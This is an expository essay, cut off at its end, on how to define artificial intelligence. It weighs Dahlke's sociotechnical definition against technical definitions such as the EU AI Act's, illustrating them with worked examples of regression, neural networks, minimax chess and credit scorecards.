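# Defining artificial intelligence by technical function and human purpose

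## What a definition of AI is for, and what "sociotechnical" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) covers many kinds of computer systems, such as chatbots, programs that find tumours in scans, and programs that recommend films or flag suspicious payments. The name dates from 1955, when the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer research project at Dartmouth College in the United States. No definition since then has satisfied everyone. Most computer scientists and lawmakers use a technical definition, which mentions only properties of the system, such as learning from data. McCarthy's group used a human-comparison definition, under which a machine is AI if it does what would take intelligence in a person. A sociotechnical definition describes both how the technology works and the human purposes it serves.

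The choice of definition matters a good deal to diffusion researchers, who study how a technology spreads among firms, workers or countries. Their basic figure is the adoption rate, the share of a population that uses the technology. Suppose that 10 firms out of 100 use a chatbot, and another 20 use only a sales forecast that a spreadsheet produces by linear regression (finding the straight line that best matches past figures). The adoption rate of AI is 10 per cent if the forecast doesn't count as AI and 30 per cent if it does, and better sampling won't settle which figure is right.

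Johannes Dahlke, an innovation researcher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, studies diffusion and is often asked what "AI" covers in that work. In *A.I. go by many names* (2024), he calls it an "infuriating truth" that the answer can be easy or difficult. Any single algorithm has a clear technical specification, but the boundaries become unclear when one generalises over many. People feel they know an intelligent machine when they meet one, but that feeling varies with time and place.

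### Reporting a meaning, stipulating one, and testing for it

Someone who asks Dahlke what AI means might want to know how people use the word, how Dahlke will use it, or how to decide whether a particular firm has any AI. Hitchcock's practical guide, *Definition*, treats these as separate tasks. A definition that reports a meaning describes existing usage and can be wrong. A definition that stipulates a meaning sets how readers should take a word in some setting. An operational definition gives a test in which the word applies if and only if a specified procedure produces a specified result.

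Ordinary usage of "AI" is messy. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) studies how people make sense of AI in news articles and on Twitter. Its table of topics about the components of AI systems includes chips, large language models (the programs behind chatbots) and smart speakers, but also venture capital, the company OpenAI and a cluster of "tech leaders" that includes Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. People can discuss venture capital in connection with AI without calling it AI. But a researcher who hopes to base a definition on ordinary usage has to find a boundary among topics this varied.

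Stipulation avoids the problem, because a bare stipulation cannot be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives the example of "raimex", an invented word for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Whoever coins it has no earlier use to match. A researcher could likewise announce that "AI" means only neural networks in a certain paper. That is legitimate until a newspaper reports that AI has reached 4 per cent of firms and readers understand the term differently. To be useful to the public, a stipulation has to fit the central cases of ordinary usage, with free choice only where usage is unsettled. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication. Mathematicians do it when they define an ordered pair as a certain kind of set. The definition has some odd consequences, which they accept because it preserves the one fact about pairs that they need.

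A diffusion study needs a test to decide which firms count as AI users. One of Hitchcock's examples of a test is a labour force survey question that separates the unemployed from other people without jobs. Another is a way to tell whether a cantaloupe in a shop is ripe. You smell it, shake it and press the stem end, and you can check the procedure by cutting some melons open afterwards. Nobody can check a test for AI that way, because two people could read every line of a program's code and still disagree about whether it was AI. Testing for AI is more like measuring length, which in Hitchcock's account nobody observes directly and which a ruler measures only against a background of theory. For a count of AI users, that background has to be a stated meaning of "AI", so the study needs an explication first and then a test that applies it.

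In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman came close to saying that a test alone can define a concept, since he identified a concept with the operations that measure it. Hitchcock sides with Robert Ennis, a critic of Bridgman, who treats a test as one way of finding out whether a word applies and leaves open that there are others. Bridgman would treat two procedures as measures of one thing only if they agreed whenever applied to the same object and each gave different results for objects that differ. A questionnaire for managers and a search through company websites would have to pass that check before anyone could safely compare the adoption rates they produce.

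A definition of AI can serve other purposes. Wang argues in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* that it gives builders their research objective, and he proposes to define intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". This may tell a programmer what to aim at, but it is little help to a statistician who has to classify a list of firms. People can also use a definition to take a position on an issue, which Hitchcock calls advocating. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) comes close to this. It defines AI as a relationship between technology and humans in which artefacts appear to perform human cognitive labour, and it labels some types of that relationship, such as displacement, "harmful" and others, such as enhancement, "beneficial". Researchers studying the diffusion of AI should keep such judgements out of the definition, because their data might help to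 show whether AI is harmful or beneficial.

### Brooks, Dahlke and the light bulb

To define AI, Dahlke first asks what a technology is, and takes the answer from Harvey Brooks, an American physicist and writer on science policy. In *Technology, Evolution, and Purpose* (1980), Brooks complained that people traditionally define technology by its physical embodiments, and preferred to define it as "knowledge of how to fulfill certain human purposes in a specifiable and reproducible way". Science, by contrast, is knowledge of how and why things are as they are. Art differs from technology because nobody can write down the steps so that a stranger gets the same result. Brooks accepted that, under this definition, management is a technology insofar as fully specifiable rules describe it, and a large bureaucracy embodies technology as much as a machine does.

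Dahlke concludes from Brooks's formula that a definition of AI must contain technical specifications and a purpose. Dahlke's example is an incandescent light bulb, which sends a current through a tungsten filament inside a glass case full of inert gas. In a footnote, Dahlke separates the goal of emitting light from "the purpose of illuminating populated space for humans". The whole proposal depends on this distinction. A bulb that burns all night in an empty warehouse reaches its goal but serves no purpose. The same bulb above a box of newly hatched chicks gives off just as much light, but the farmer wants it for the warmth.

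Dahlke then replaces the filament with a microchip, which turns the bulb into an LED, and remarks that the purpose stays the same and that the technical specifications "remain comparable". The remark about specifications overstates the similarity. A filament glows because it is hot, while an LED gives off light when electrons in a semiconductor drop to a lower energy. The two bulbs share a socket, a rough shape and a job. The example therefore supports Dahlke's case better than Dahlke's description of it suggests, because people kept calling it a light bulb through a complete change of mechanism, since they still used it for the same purpose.

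People have long been reluctant to bring purpose into technical matters. Robert Morison, whose essay appeared beside Brooks's in the journal *Daedalus*, traced this reluctance to Galileo, and wrote that scientists since then have explained events by what came before them and avoided talk of what things are for. He added that positive purposes, which once seemed too obvious to discuss, turn out to be "very difficult to characterize precisely or measure quantitatively". This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to include a purpose in a definition and then use that definition for counting. A surveyor can expect one answer from an engineer about what a program does, but the engineer, the manager who bought it and the clerk who uses it may give three different answers about what it is for.

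### From the coal face to Brooks

Dahlke calls a definition with both ingredients sociotechnical. The word is some thirty years older than Brooks's essay and comes from research on coal mining by the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981), a founding member of the institute, dates the concept to 1949, when coal was Britain's chief source of power. Productivity in the newly nationalised industry was not keeping pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent.

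Ken Bamforth, a former miner then training at the institute, visited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and returned with news of a new seam, the Haighmoor. Most of the industry used "longwall" working, which brought miners together in large numbers, gave each man a single task and left coordination to supervisors, whose control Trist describes as coercive. At the Haighmoor, better control of the roof had made shorter faces possible, and miners worked in small groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely managed themselves, as miners had done before mechanization. Trist reports low absenteeism, few accidents and high productivity.

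This is thin evidence that self-managing groups dig more coal, because it concerns one seam with its own technical conditions and comes from an enthusiast's account some thirty years later. But Trist's main point needs less support. A single mechanised seam with a different organisation is enough to refute the engineers' assumption that machinery dictates organisation. Trist therefore proposed seeing a workplace as a socio-technical system, made of people and equipment, whose economic performance and job satisfaction depend on how well the two fit together.

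The word then spread to other fields. Dahlke's earliest reference for it is a 1971 article by R. Cooper and M. Foster, "Sociotechnical systems", in the journal *American Psychologist*. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, place that article in the literature on technology in the workplace, and also find the word in systems engineering, the philosophy of technology and research on AI itself. Its meaning varies from field to field, but Kudina and van de Poel conclude that writers in all of them agree that social factors matter as well as technological ones. Dahlke also mentions a related word, "sociomaterial", citing the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad, for the view that people and material things are so entangled in practice that neither comes first or exists apart from the other.

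Brooks used "sociotechnical" in a wide sense, in which a technology includes the management and social arrangements needed for its widespread use. The car as a technological system, for example, includes service stations, highways, credit, insurance and traffic law. Brooks also listed inventions that involved complete systems, with organisations and markets attached, starting with the Edison electric light.

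Dahlke's light bulb example is either this one or a descendant of it. Dahlke quotes Brooks approvingly on supporting systems, but the essay's account of the bulb leaves out the power station and the electricity bill, and its definition of AI includes a purpose but no supporting systems. Dahlke therefore uses "sociotechnical" more narrowly than Trist or Brooks did. I think this helps diffusion research, because if AI included the organisation around it, it would be hard to ask whether an organisation had adopted AI. The drawback is that the definition leaves out the staff, rules and customers that determine how a system turns out.

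Brooks and Dahlke are also compatible on the boundary between a technology and its social effects. Brooks counted these effects as consequences of living with the technology, and so not part of it. If the definition of AI includes purpose but not effects, a program that a firm buys to save labour is still AI even if it saves none.

### Why AI is harder to define than a bulb

A light bulb's purpose stays the same whichever of a couple of mechanisms it uses. Dahlke points out that AI has a very wide range of both uses and techniques. Economists call it a general-purpose technology because of its many uses. Its techniques include expert systems, which apply rules to a store of knowledge that people have curated, neural networks, which adjust millions of internal numbers until their outputs match examples, and genetic algorithms, which develop better solutions from earlier ones. A bank, a hospital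 or a games company may use any of these. "AI" is therefore an umbrella term for many techniques and uses.

One solution is to define AI more generally. The best-known classification of such definitions is in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which Dahlke draws on. Russell and Norvig sort definitions by whether they compare a machine with people or with an ideal they call rationality, or doing the "right thing", and by whether they concern thinking or behaviour.

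| | Compared with people | Compared with an ideal |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking** | The program reasons by the steps a person would take | The program draws correct inferences, as in formal logic |
| **Behaving** | The program passes for a person in conversation (the Turing test) | The program acts to get the best expected outcome (the rational agent) |

Researchers have worked in each cell. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, for instance, cared less about whether their General Problem Solver of 1961 got the right answers than about whether its steps and their timing matched those of human subjects. Russell and Norvig favour the rational agent. They argue that logic is only one way to reach a good action, since a person pulls a hand back from a hot stove without any inference, and that mathematics can define rationality exactly, whereas human behaviour is a poor target for engineers. They compare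 AI to flight, which succeeded once inventors stopped imitating birds and started using wind tunnels.

Dahlke reduces this grid to its two columns, calling the right-hand one the "rationalistic" approach and the left-hand one the "humanistic" approach, and drops the distinction between thinking and behaving. Dahlke then labels nine existing definitions, six as rationalistic and three as humanistic. Five of the nine come from governments and public bodies, including the OECD and the European Union, and of these only the British definition is labelled humanistic.

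Neither column covers what people want the machine for. Dahlke has to add this by asking why intelligent behaviour is desirable, and answers that it creates value, most directly by making people more productive. That answer comes from economics and management research. Nothing in McCarthy's proposal or Turing's test implies it, so someone could accept the human-comparison definition and still deny that AI exists to raise productivity.

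### Dahlke's definition, clause by clause

The definition has a long technical sentence and a short one about purpose. AI "refers to digital machine-based systems", which excludes clockwork and people. The systems "process inputs, infer concepts, and generate outputs". Almost any program has inputs and outputs, so "infer concepts" is the phrase that separates AI from other programs. Dahlke uses it to mean concept learning, which is forming new categories or features from data rather than fitting a model that a person has already specified. The spreadsheet forecast is therefore not AI under this definition, because its user chose the variables. The systems do all this "for explicit or implicit objectives", where an objective is a goal internal to the system, such as keeping its prediction errors small. They operate "to varying degrees of autonomy", which sets no minimum and so excludes nothing.

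The definition also includes a purpose. People expect meeting those objectives to "automate human labor and/or augment human intelligence", which means that the machine does a task in a person's place or helps a person who still does it. In the light bulb comparison, keeping errors small corresponds to emitting light, and reducing a clerk's workload corresponds to lighting a room for the person in it.

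Dahlke accepts that readers may disagree with the exact wording but insists that any sociotechnical definition must have three parts: a broad account of technical function, with concept learning separating AI from older information technology; a clear purpose; and room for users' changing expectations of how AI behaves. Dahlke is telling other people what their definitions must contain, which is advocacy in Hitchcock's sense and needs arguments that stipulating a meaning for one research programme could do without.

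Of the three parts, changing expectations are the hardest to find in the definition itself. The only trace is the word "expected", which qualifies the purpose, while the expectations Dahlke describes concern the machine's behaviour. Someone who read only the definition's two sentences would not learn that a system might count as AI in one decade and as ordinary software in the next. Nor can the two sentences be used to classify firms until someone turns "infer concepts" into a question that a manager can answer.

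Dahlke names the purpose inconsistently, quoting Brooks on "human purposes" and then asking for a "clear social purpose". "Human" is the better word because "social purpose" suggests a benefit to society, and a firm that automates its invoices usually has a more modest aim.

The essay consists of a few pages of argument and a table, with one worked example (linear regression) and no data. Searches for its title find copies and a machine-generated listing, but no work that cites or responds to it. Objections to its definition therefore have to come from arguments about other definitions or from testing the definition on cases.

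## The technical part: systems that infer from inputs

Dahlke's definition would be shorter and easier to apply if it left out what people want AI for, and there is a good case for doing that. Suppose a hospital uses a program to flag unusual X-rays and an airport uses the same program to flag unusual luggage. With a technical definition, an auditor can read the code and the engineers' records of how they built it, and reach one answer for both sites. The auditor would also have to interview the managers at both sites if the definition included purpose.

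Lawyers have a further reason to prefer a technical definition. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on companies that sell or use "AI systems", so a company needs to know whether its program is one before selling it. According to the law-firm blog Data Protection Report, fines can reach 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices and 3 per cent for breaches of the rules on high-risk systems. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) write in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* that an official with no technical training should be able to apply a legal definition from its text alone, and that each element should match something the official can observe or find in documents. Officials can find evidence of an algorithm in files, but buyers often don't write down why they wanted the system.

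No technical definition has met that standard yet. Simple statistics causes most of the trouble, so it helps to see exactly what a simple statistical program does.

### Learning from three weeks of orders

In the best-known technical definition of learning, from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*, a program learns from experience E if E improves its performance on some class of tasks T, as measured by P. Dahlke lists this first in a table of definitions of AI, although it defines learning and does not mention intelligence.

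For example, a shop might receive 2,000 orders in its first week, 3,000 in its second and 5,000 in its third. With orders counted in thousands, these are the points (1,2), (2,3) and (3,5). The experience E is this record, the task T is to forecast a later week, and P is the squared error of the forecast. Linear regression finds the line with the smallest total squared error on the recorded points. The average week is 2 and the average number of orders is 10/3. For each week, the difference from the average week is multiplied by the difference of its orders from the average, and the three products add up to 3. The squared differences of the weeks add up to 2. The slope is therefore 3/2 = 1.5, and the intercept is 10/3 − 1.5 × 2 = 1/3.

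The line forecasts 6,333 orders for week 4. A line through only the first two weeks would have forecast 5,000. If 6,000 orders arrive, the third week of experience has cut the error from 1,000 to 333. An extra week helps on average, though not every time, as long as the underlying trend is straight. By Mitchell's definition, the spreadsheet has learned. So has a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from the average of past days, provided the season is stable enough for more days to improve the average.

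Mitchell's definition is also too narrow to define AI. An expert system that applies doctors' rules to a list of symptoms does no better on its thousandth patient than on its first, so it doesn't learn, yet researchers have called such programs AI for decades.

In the regression, a person chose which variables to use. LASSO regression hands over part of that choice. It finds the intercept *a* and the slopes *b* that minimise

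½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − a − Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|

where yᵢ is the number of orders in week i and xᵢⱼ is the value of variable j in that week. The first part is the ordinary squared error, halved for convenience. The second part charges a price, λ, for every unit of slope. This price stays the same however small the slope gets, so if a variable reduces the error by too little to cover it, the slope of that variable ends up at exactly zero.

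Suppose the shop also records how far each week's temperature was from normal: 1, −2 and 1 degrees. Ordinary regression uses both variables and gives 1/3 + 1.5 × week + 1/6 × temperature, which passes through all three points. Any three order figures could be matched this way, because the formula has three adjustable numbers. With λ set to 1, LASSO lowers the slope for weeks from 1.5 to 1 and the slope for temperature from 1/6 to 0, so temperature no longer affects the forecast. With λ set to 3, the slope for weeks is also 0, and the forecast is 3,333 orders every week.

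A small neural network can fit the original points too. Let it have two "hidden units", each of which multiplies the week by a weight, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. The network then takes a weighted sum of the two results and adds a constant. One possible setting is

1 + max(0, x) + max(0, x − 2)

which gives exactly 2, 3 and 5. The second unit contributes nothing until week 2 has passed, so the network now contains a category, "weeks after the second", that nobody put into the data. Its forecast for week 4 is 7,000, which is further out than the straight line's if 6,000 orders arrive. Mitchell's P would favour the regression here.

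### Where model fitting shades into concept learning

Dahlke draws the line between older software and AI by separating the regression, which fits a model that a person specified, from the network, which learns concepts. The difference is real at these two extremes. The shopkeeper decided that weeks matter, and no amount of data would add a turning point to the model. Training a network to sort photographs creates a very large number of features, some of which come to respond to edges, textures or faces without anyone having designed them.

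LASSO falls between the two, as Dahlke acknowledges. It selects variables, which ordinary regression can't do, but only from a list a person drew up, and it creates no new ones. Dahlke also treats logistic regression as borderline, which is a mistake by Dahlke's own criterion because the user still chooses every variable. Logistic regression takes the same weighted sum, s, as linear regression and passes it through an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), to turn it into a probability.

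The line also blurs in a way that Dahlke doesn't discuss. A person fixed the little network's formula in advance, and training only had to find seven numbers for it: two weights and two constants inside the units, two weights on their results and one final constant. In that sense a neural network is also a specified model that somebody fits to data. But some of its numbers determine the features, whereas the numbers in a regression only determine how much each given feature counts. The shopkeeper could also get the same forecasts without a network, by adding a column for "weeks since the second week" to the spreadsheet and running an ordinary regression on both columns. The finished formulas would be identical, so an auditor who saw only the formula could not tell whether a person or the data had supplied the concept.

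Dahlke also holds that whether linear regression counts as AI depends on its goal. If the goal is to produce an estimate from a predefined model of the world, Dahlke grants that regression meets the formal definition of machine learning "or even AI". If the goal is for a program to develop its own model of the world, regression does not meet the definition. The code doesn't determine which goal applies, so even the technical half of Dahlke's definition requires the person classifying the program to choose one.

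### From a list of techniques to seven elements

The 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which Dahlke quotes, combined a general description of software that generates outputs for human-defined objectives with a list of techniques that the European Commission, the EU's executive, could update. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin (2026) describes why critics opposed the list and how lawmakers removed it. The list, set out in an annex, covered general statistical procedures and optimisation methods as well as machine learning, and critics objected that this would take in much conventional software. Others doubted that officials could update it quickly enough, or feared that it would miss techniques nobody had invented yet. In a compromise draft, the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, replaced the annex with two recitals (explanatory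 paragraphs) that named logistic regression as a machine-learning technique. The final Act defines AI without a list, and its recitals no longer mention logistic regression.

That definition is Article 3(1), and it follows the OECD's wording, as revised in 2023, very closely. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), first published in February of that year and formally adopted on 29 July, divide it into seven elements. An AI system is

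1. a machine-based system
2. that operates with varying levels of autonomy,
3. that may adapt after deployment,
4. and that, for explicit or implicit objectives,
5. infers from its input how to produce outputs,
6. for example predictions, content, recommendations or decisions,
7. that can affect physical or virtual environments.

Six of these exclude very little. Anything that runs on a computer is machine-based. The Commission treats a system as autonomous enough if it takes typed input and produces an output that no person exactly specified. Because a system only "may" adapt, one that never changes after release still qualifies. An objective can be implicit, and it is hard to think of useful software without one. The Commission distinguishes a system's objective from the purpose a company has for it. The Commission also concedes that ordinary software makes predictions and recommendations,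 and it includes flows of data in "virtual environments".

According to Recital 12 of the EU AI Act, the capability to infer distinguishes AI systems from simpler software and from systems that run on rules defined solely by people. The Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring mainly to the phase when engineers build a system. The OECD's *What is AI?* similarly explains that the phrase also covers the stage when someone derives a model from data. On this reading, a spam filter infers because it learned to sort emails by training on labelled examples, and it would remain an AI system even if nobody ever retrained it.

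The Commission names two families of techniques that enable inference: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The second family draws conclusions from facts and rules that experts have encoded, as early medical diagnosis programs did. Dahlke's definition is narrower because it requires an AI system to infer concepts, and experts supplied the concepts in those diagnostic programs along with the rules.

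### Regression, chess and averages

The section of the guidelines on what falls outside the definition should be the most useful one for a company unsure about its software, but the European Commission's reasons there are hard to reconcile with one another or with the Act. Paragraph 42, the most disputed, excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission accepts that these models "have the capacity to infer" but holds that they do not go beyond "basic data processing". It adds that one sign of this could be that people have used a system "in consolidated manner for many years".

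Readers disagree about what the paragraph excludes. Data Protection Report took it to mean that linear and logistic regression could fall outside the Act, which would suit banks and insurers that use these methods to score borrowers and price policies. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, reached the opposite conclusion in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It argues that the Commission excludes regression only when it is used to make other calculations run better. On this reading, the Act still covers a regression that decides who receives public assistance, because it adjusts a model for making decisions, which the Commission treats differently in paragraph 45.

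The Commission's examples support the ICCL. One is a weather simulation in which machine learning replaces slow calculations of cloud physics, and another is a satellite network that uses machine learning to allocate bandwidth. Neither has much to do with regression. But the sentence about the capacity to infer refers to "those models", and the only models named before it are regressions. Poretschkin adds that fitting a regression and training any machine-learning model are both optimisation problems, because both minimise a measure of error. Excluding regression on that ground would therefore mean excluding neural networks too.

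The weather example is awkward for a purely technical definition. The Commission would exclude a neural network that approximates cloud physics because it only accelerates an established simulation. The same kind of network would count as AI if it sorted job applicants. So the exclusion depends on the network's purpose, although Article 3(1) contains nothing about intended use.

The guidelines also conflict with Recital 12, under which an AI system's ability to infer "transcends basic data processing" because it makes learning, reasoning or modelling possible. ICCL and Poretschkin both point out that, on this wording, a model that infers can't be basic data processing. The Commission writes elsewhere of systems that infer only "in a narrow manner", so it could argue that the recital describes the richer inference found in AI systems. But the test would then be how much a system infers rather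 than whether it infers, and neither Article 3(1) nor the guidelines set a threshold.

ICCL calls the appeal to long use "bizarre" and considers the age of a method irrelevant. Age isn't a technical property, since a program's code is the same whether its technique is new or fifty years old. The appeal to long use also writes the AI effect, the habit of no longer calling a technique AI once it has become ordinary, into an official reading of the law. Data Protection Report suggests a sensible motive, that the Act may be meant for new technologies whose risks people don't yet understand. But the Commission doesn't apply that idea consistently. It counts "early generation expert systems" for medical diagnosis as AI, although some of them are about as old as computerised credit scoring. A few pages later, it gives "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" as an example of software that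 is not AI, without explaining how to tell the two groups apart.

The Commission contradicts itself more sharply on chess. In paragraph 39 it lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make a system AI, but in paragraph 48 it excludes a chess program that uses minimax, which is a search method. Minimax examines possible moves, the opponent's replies to each and so on to some depth, and scores the final positions with a formula written by a person. It assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. If move A allows replies that score +3 and −5, and move B allows replies that score +1 and 0, A is worth −5 and B is worth 0, so the program plays B.

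The Commission excludes the chess program because it follows predefined rules and can assess positions without learning from data. But expert systems don't learn from data either, and the Commission includes them. People wrote the rules for both kinds of system, and in both the computer combines those rules to reach a result that nobody wrote down. The OECD, whose definition the EU borrowed, uses Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to show how a system built by hand can still be AI. Engineers gave Deep Blue the rules for legal moves, and most of its good moves came from reasoning about how the game might continue.

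Other technical definitions would treat the chess program as a central example of AI. Nolle (2025), in *Towards a Technical Definition of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Software Systems*, surveys techniques from symbolic logic to machine learning and concludes that they all share heuristic search, the use of rules of thumb to search a set of possibilities too large to check completely. Minimax chess is a standard example, whereas fitting a straight line to three weeks of orders requires no search because a formula gives the answer. Nolle's proposal has the advantage of relying on a single principle, but it classifies a chess program differently from the guidelines, even though both definitions are technical. Restricting a definition to technical properties therefore doesn't produce agreement unless people also agree on which properties matter.

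The last group of exclusions consists of simple prediction systems, such as a forecast of a shop's sales from their past average. Most people would accept excluding these, but the rule behind the exclusion is harder to accept. In paragraph 49, the European Commission excludes any system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if it technically uses machine learning. Applied literally, this means that a neural network that forecasts no better than an average is not AI, but the same network could become AI when a shop with more complicated sales installs it. An inspector would have to build a simple statistical model and compare its performance with the network's. There is also no clear line between "basic" and "advanced" methods, as Data Protection Report observes.

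The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically and rules out a complete list of the systems it covers or excludes. These cautions are reasonable for a fast-moving technology, but companies still lack the legal certainty that was one of the main attractions of a technical definition.

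### Two credit scorecards

The dispute over regression matters most in lending. Annex III of the AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, but many banks score customers with logistic regression, which may not be AI under the Act. In June 2026 Poretschkin, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems in Germany, proposed settling such cases with a five-level scale based on how much of the way a system turns inputs into outputs comes from data. The scale covers only systems that learn from data, so it can't place a hand-coded chess program or an expert system.

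| Level | What the data settle | Examples | Status under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Hand-written rules, simple counts | Outside |
| 1 | The numbers in a formula that a person chose | Linear and logistic regression | Unclear; outside if paragraph 42 excludes regression |
| 2 | Which of several listed options to use | LASSO, automatic selection of variables | Unclear |
| 3a | Explicit rules or categories | Decision trees | Inside |
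| 3b | Similarities between cases, with no explicit rules | Classifying a case by its nearest neighbours | Inside |
| 4 | The features themselves | Deep neural networks | Inside |

Poretschkin does not claim that the scale fixes the legal threshold. Someone could argue that estimating a slope counts as deriving a model from data, which would bring Level 1 within the definition. The scale does ensure that people treat similar cases alike.

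Poretschkin's scale does not match Dahlke's concept learning. A program that sorts customers into five groups by their buying habits is doing concept learning, because it forms categories that nobody specified. Poretschkin puts it at Level 1, beside linear regression, because a person fixed the number of groups. A nearest-neighbour program is at Level 3b, although it only compares each case with stored ones and forms no new categories or features. So a firm could have AI according to Dahlke but not on Poretschkin's scale, or the reverse.

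To illustrate the levels, Poretschkin built two scorecards from a public set of 150,000 borrowers, with 70 per cent of the records used to build them and the rest to test them. A scorecard gives points for facts about a borrower, such as income, and adds them up. Both excluded age and number of dependants on ethical grounds, and both used logistic regression to set the points. They differed in how borrowers were divided into bins, such as income bands.

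For one scorecard, a decision tree chose the bins using entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is. If a share p of the group defaults, its entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is zero when everyone has the same outcome and highest when half default. The tree tries possible cuts in income and keeps the one that most reduces entropy, measured as the entropy before the cut minus the average entropy of the two groups after it, weighted by their size. It then repeats this inside each group. Poretschkin set limits, such as at least 5 per cent of borrowers in every bin. Another automatic procedure added variables one at a time as long as each improved the predictions by a set amount. Because a tree builds its own categories, Poretschkin puts the whole scorecard at Level 3a.

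The other scorecard is Level 1 because Poretschkin chose its bins and variables by hand, with the help of summary statistics, and only the final regression learned from data.

The two scorecards performed almost equally well. On the test data, the chance that the scorecard rated a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter was 85.2 per cent with the tree's bands and 85.0 per cent with the bands set by hand. Both grouped borrowers by how often they had recently been 30 to 59 days late with a payment (never, once or more than once), adding 8 points for never and subtracting 13 or 14 for once. They differed more on income, which the tree split into eight bands, with the first cut at 3,332.50 a month, while the hand-built scorecard used five, with the first cut at 3,000. This is a single dataset, smaller than a bank would use, but the classification does not depend on performance.

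A customer who lost 13 points for a late payment could not tell which scorecard was responsible, and neither could an auditor who had only the finished table. Poretschkin's main conclusion is that the whole workflow determines the level and the final regression alone would give the wrong answer, so the auditor needs the records of how the bank built the table. This makes a technical definition harder to check by inspection, but it can still be checked, since companies can keep such records and regulators can demand them.

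Human intervention is harder to classify. Poretschkin holds that an expert who merges two of the tree's income bands leaves the scorecard at Level 3a, while an expert who discards the tree's bands and draws new ones "destroys the capability to infer". There is no marked point between the two at which the level changes. Even if an expert redrew every band, the variables would still have been chosen automatically, and since Poretschkin rates a system by its highest component, the scorecard ought to fall only to Level 2. A bank that wanted to avoid the Act would have a reason to redraw the bands by hand, though its customers would get much the same scores.

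One option is to define AI broadly and let the law's other rules determine which systems face requirements. The OECD takes this approach, with a definition that covers both simple and complex systems and lets governments add criteria for particular contexts. The Commission notes that the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act, so a bank's regression could count as AI without creating legal obligations for every shop that uses regression. A researcher who used the same broad definition to study the spread of AI would have no further rules to narrow the results, and would count most firms that forecast sales in a spreadsheet as users of AI.

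### One family of definitions, and the line between model and system

Many official bodies define AI technically, an agreement Dahlke calls a "rationalistic consensus". In March 2026 Sun and colleagues published a review of the academic literature from 2012 onwards, in which 37 of 896 papers met their criteria, and of more than 80 documents from governments, standards bodies and other organisations. They found that most of the official definitions descend from the OECD's, which was itself adapted from Russell and Norvig's textbook description of an agent that perceives an environment and acts on it. The American standards agency NIST cites the OECD as a source, and the EU's text moved towards the OECD's while the OECD was revising its definition with the EU's negotiations in view. The agreement is useful for trade and regulation, but it is weak evidence that the definition is right, because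 the bodies borrowed from one another.

Errors spread by the same route, and Sun and colleagues trace one through the word "model". In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of the environment, as a map represents a town. By 2024 it described a model as a core component that a system uses to make inferences, though the same document contained several other accounts. The description changed as the technology did, because a large language model generates text and is not obviously a representation of anything. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a model, once its makers have tuned it to be helpful, is at most an imprecise model of the perfect assistant.

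For neural networks, they propose defining an AI model as trained parameters and their architecture, the computational structure that the parameters fit into. An AI system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects everything. They decide whether an item belongs to the model by asking whether the system needs it to make inferences, whether it changes during training and whether it usually stays fixed afterwards. A chatbot's weights meet these criteria, but the user's question does not because it is only an input. The operator's standing instructions and any database of documents that the chatbot consults belong to the system rather than the model, since they may shape its answers but contain no trained parameters.

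A Chinese court had to distinguish the system from the model when it convicted the developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material. It held the developers at fault because components of their system, and not the underlying model, had elicited the material. The distinction also helps researchers who study the spread of AI choose what to count. A firm that subscribes to a chatbot adopts a system and may never know which model it uses. Two firms can use the same model in a homework tutor and a legal search tool, so questions about what people want from AI have to be about the system.

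However, the proposal does not separate AI from other software. The shop's regression has fitted parameters (1.5 and 1/3), an architecture (y = a + bx) and an interface (a spreadsheet), so it would fit the same description if Sun and colleagues had not limited that description to neural networks. They accept that the boundary between AI and other systems can be fuzzy.

### The 2026 amendment

The EU amended the AI Act for the first time in July 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Lawmakers left the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, which gives banks another 16 months to work out whether their regressions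 count as AI systems. It also adds definitions of two sizes of company to Article 3 and rewrites the definition of "safety component", which had not been clear enough for companies to apply. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.

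## The purpose part: a machine's objective and what people want it for

Dahlke objects that technical definitions give AI a goal but no purpose. In the EU's AI Act, the 2026 definition of "safety component" refers to intended purpose, but the definition of an AI system in the same article still mentions only objectives. The Act therefore follows the main alternative to Dahlke's proposal by leaving purpose out of the definition of AI and using it elsewhere.

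### An assistant for one department

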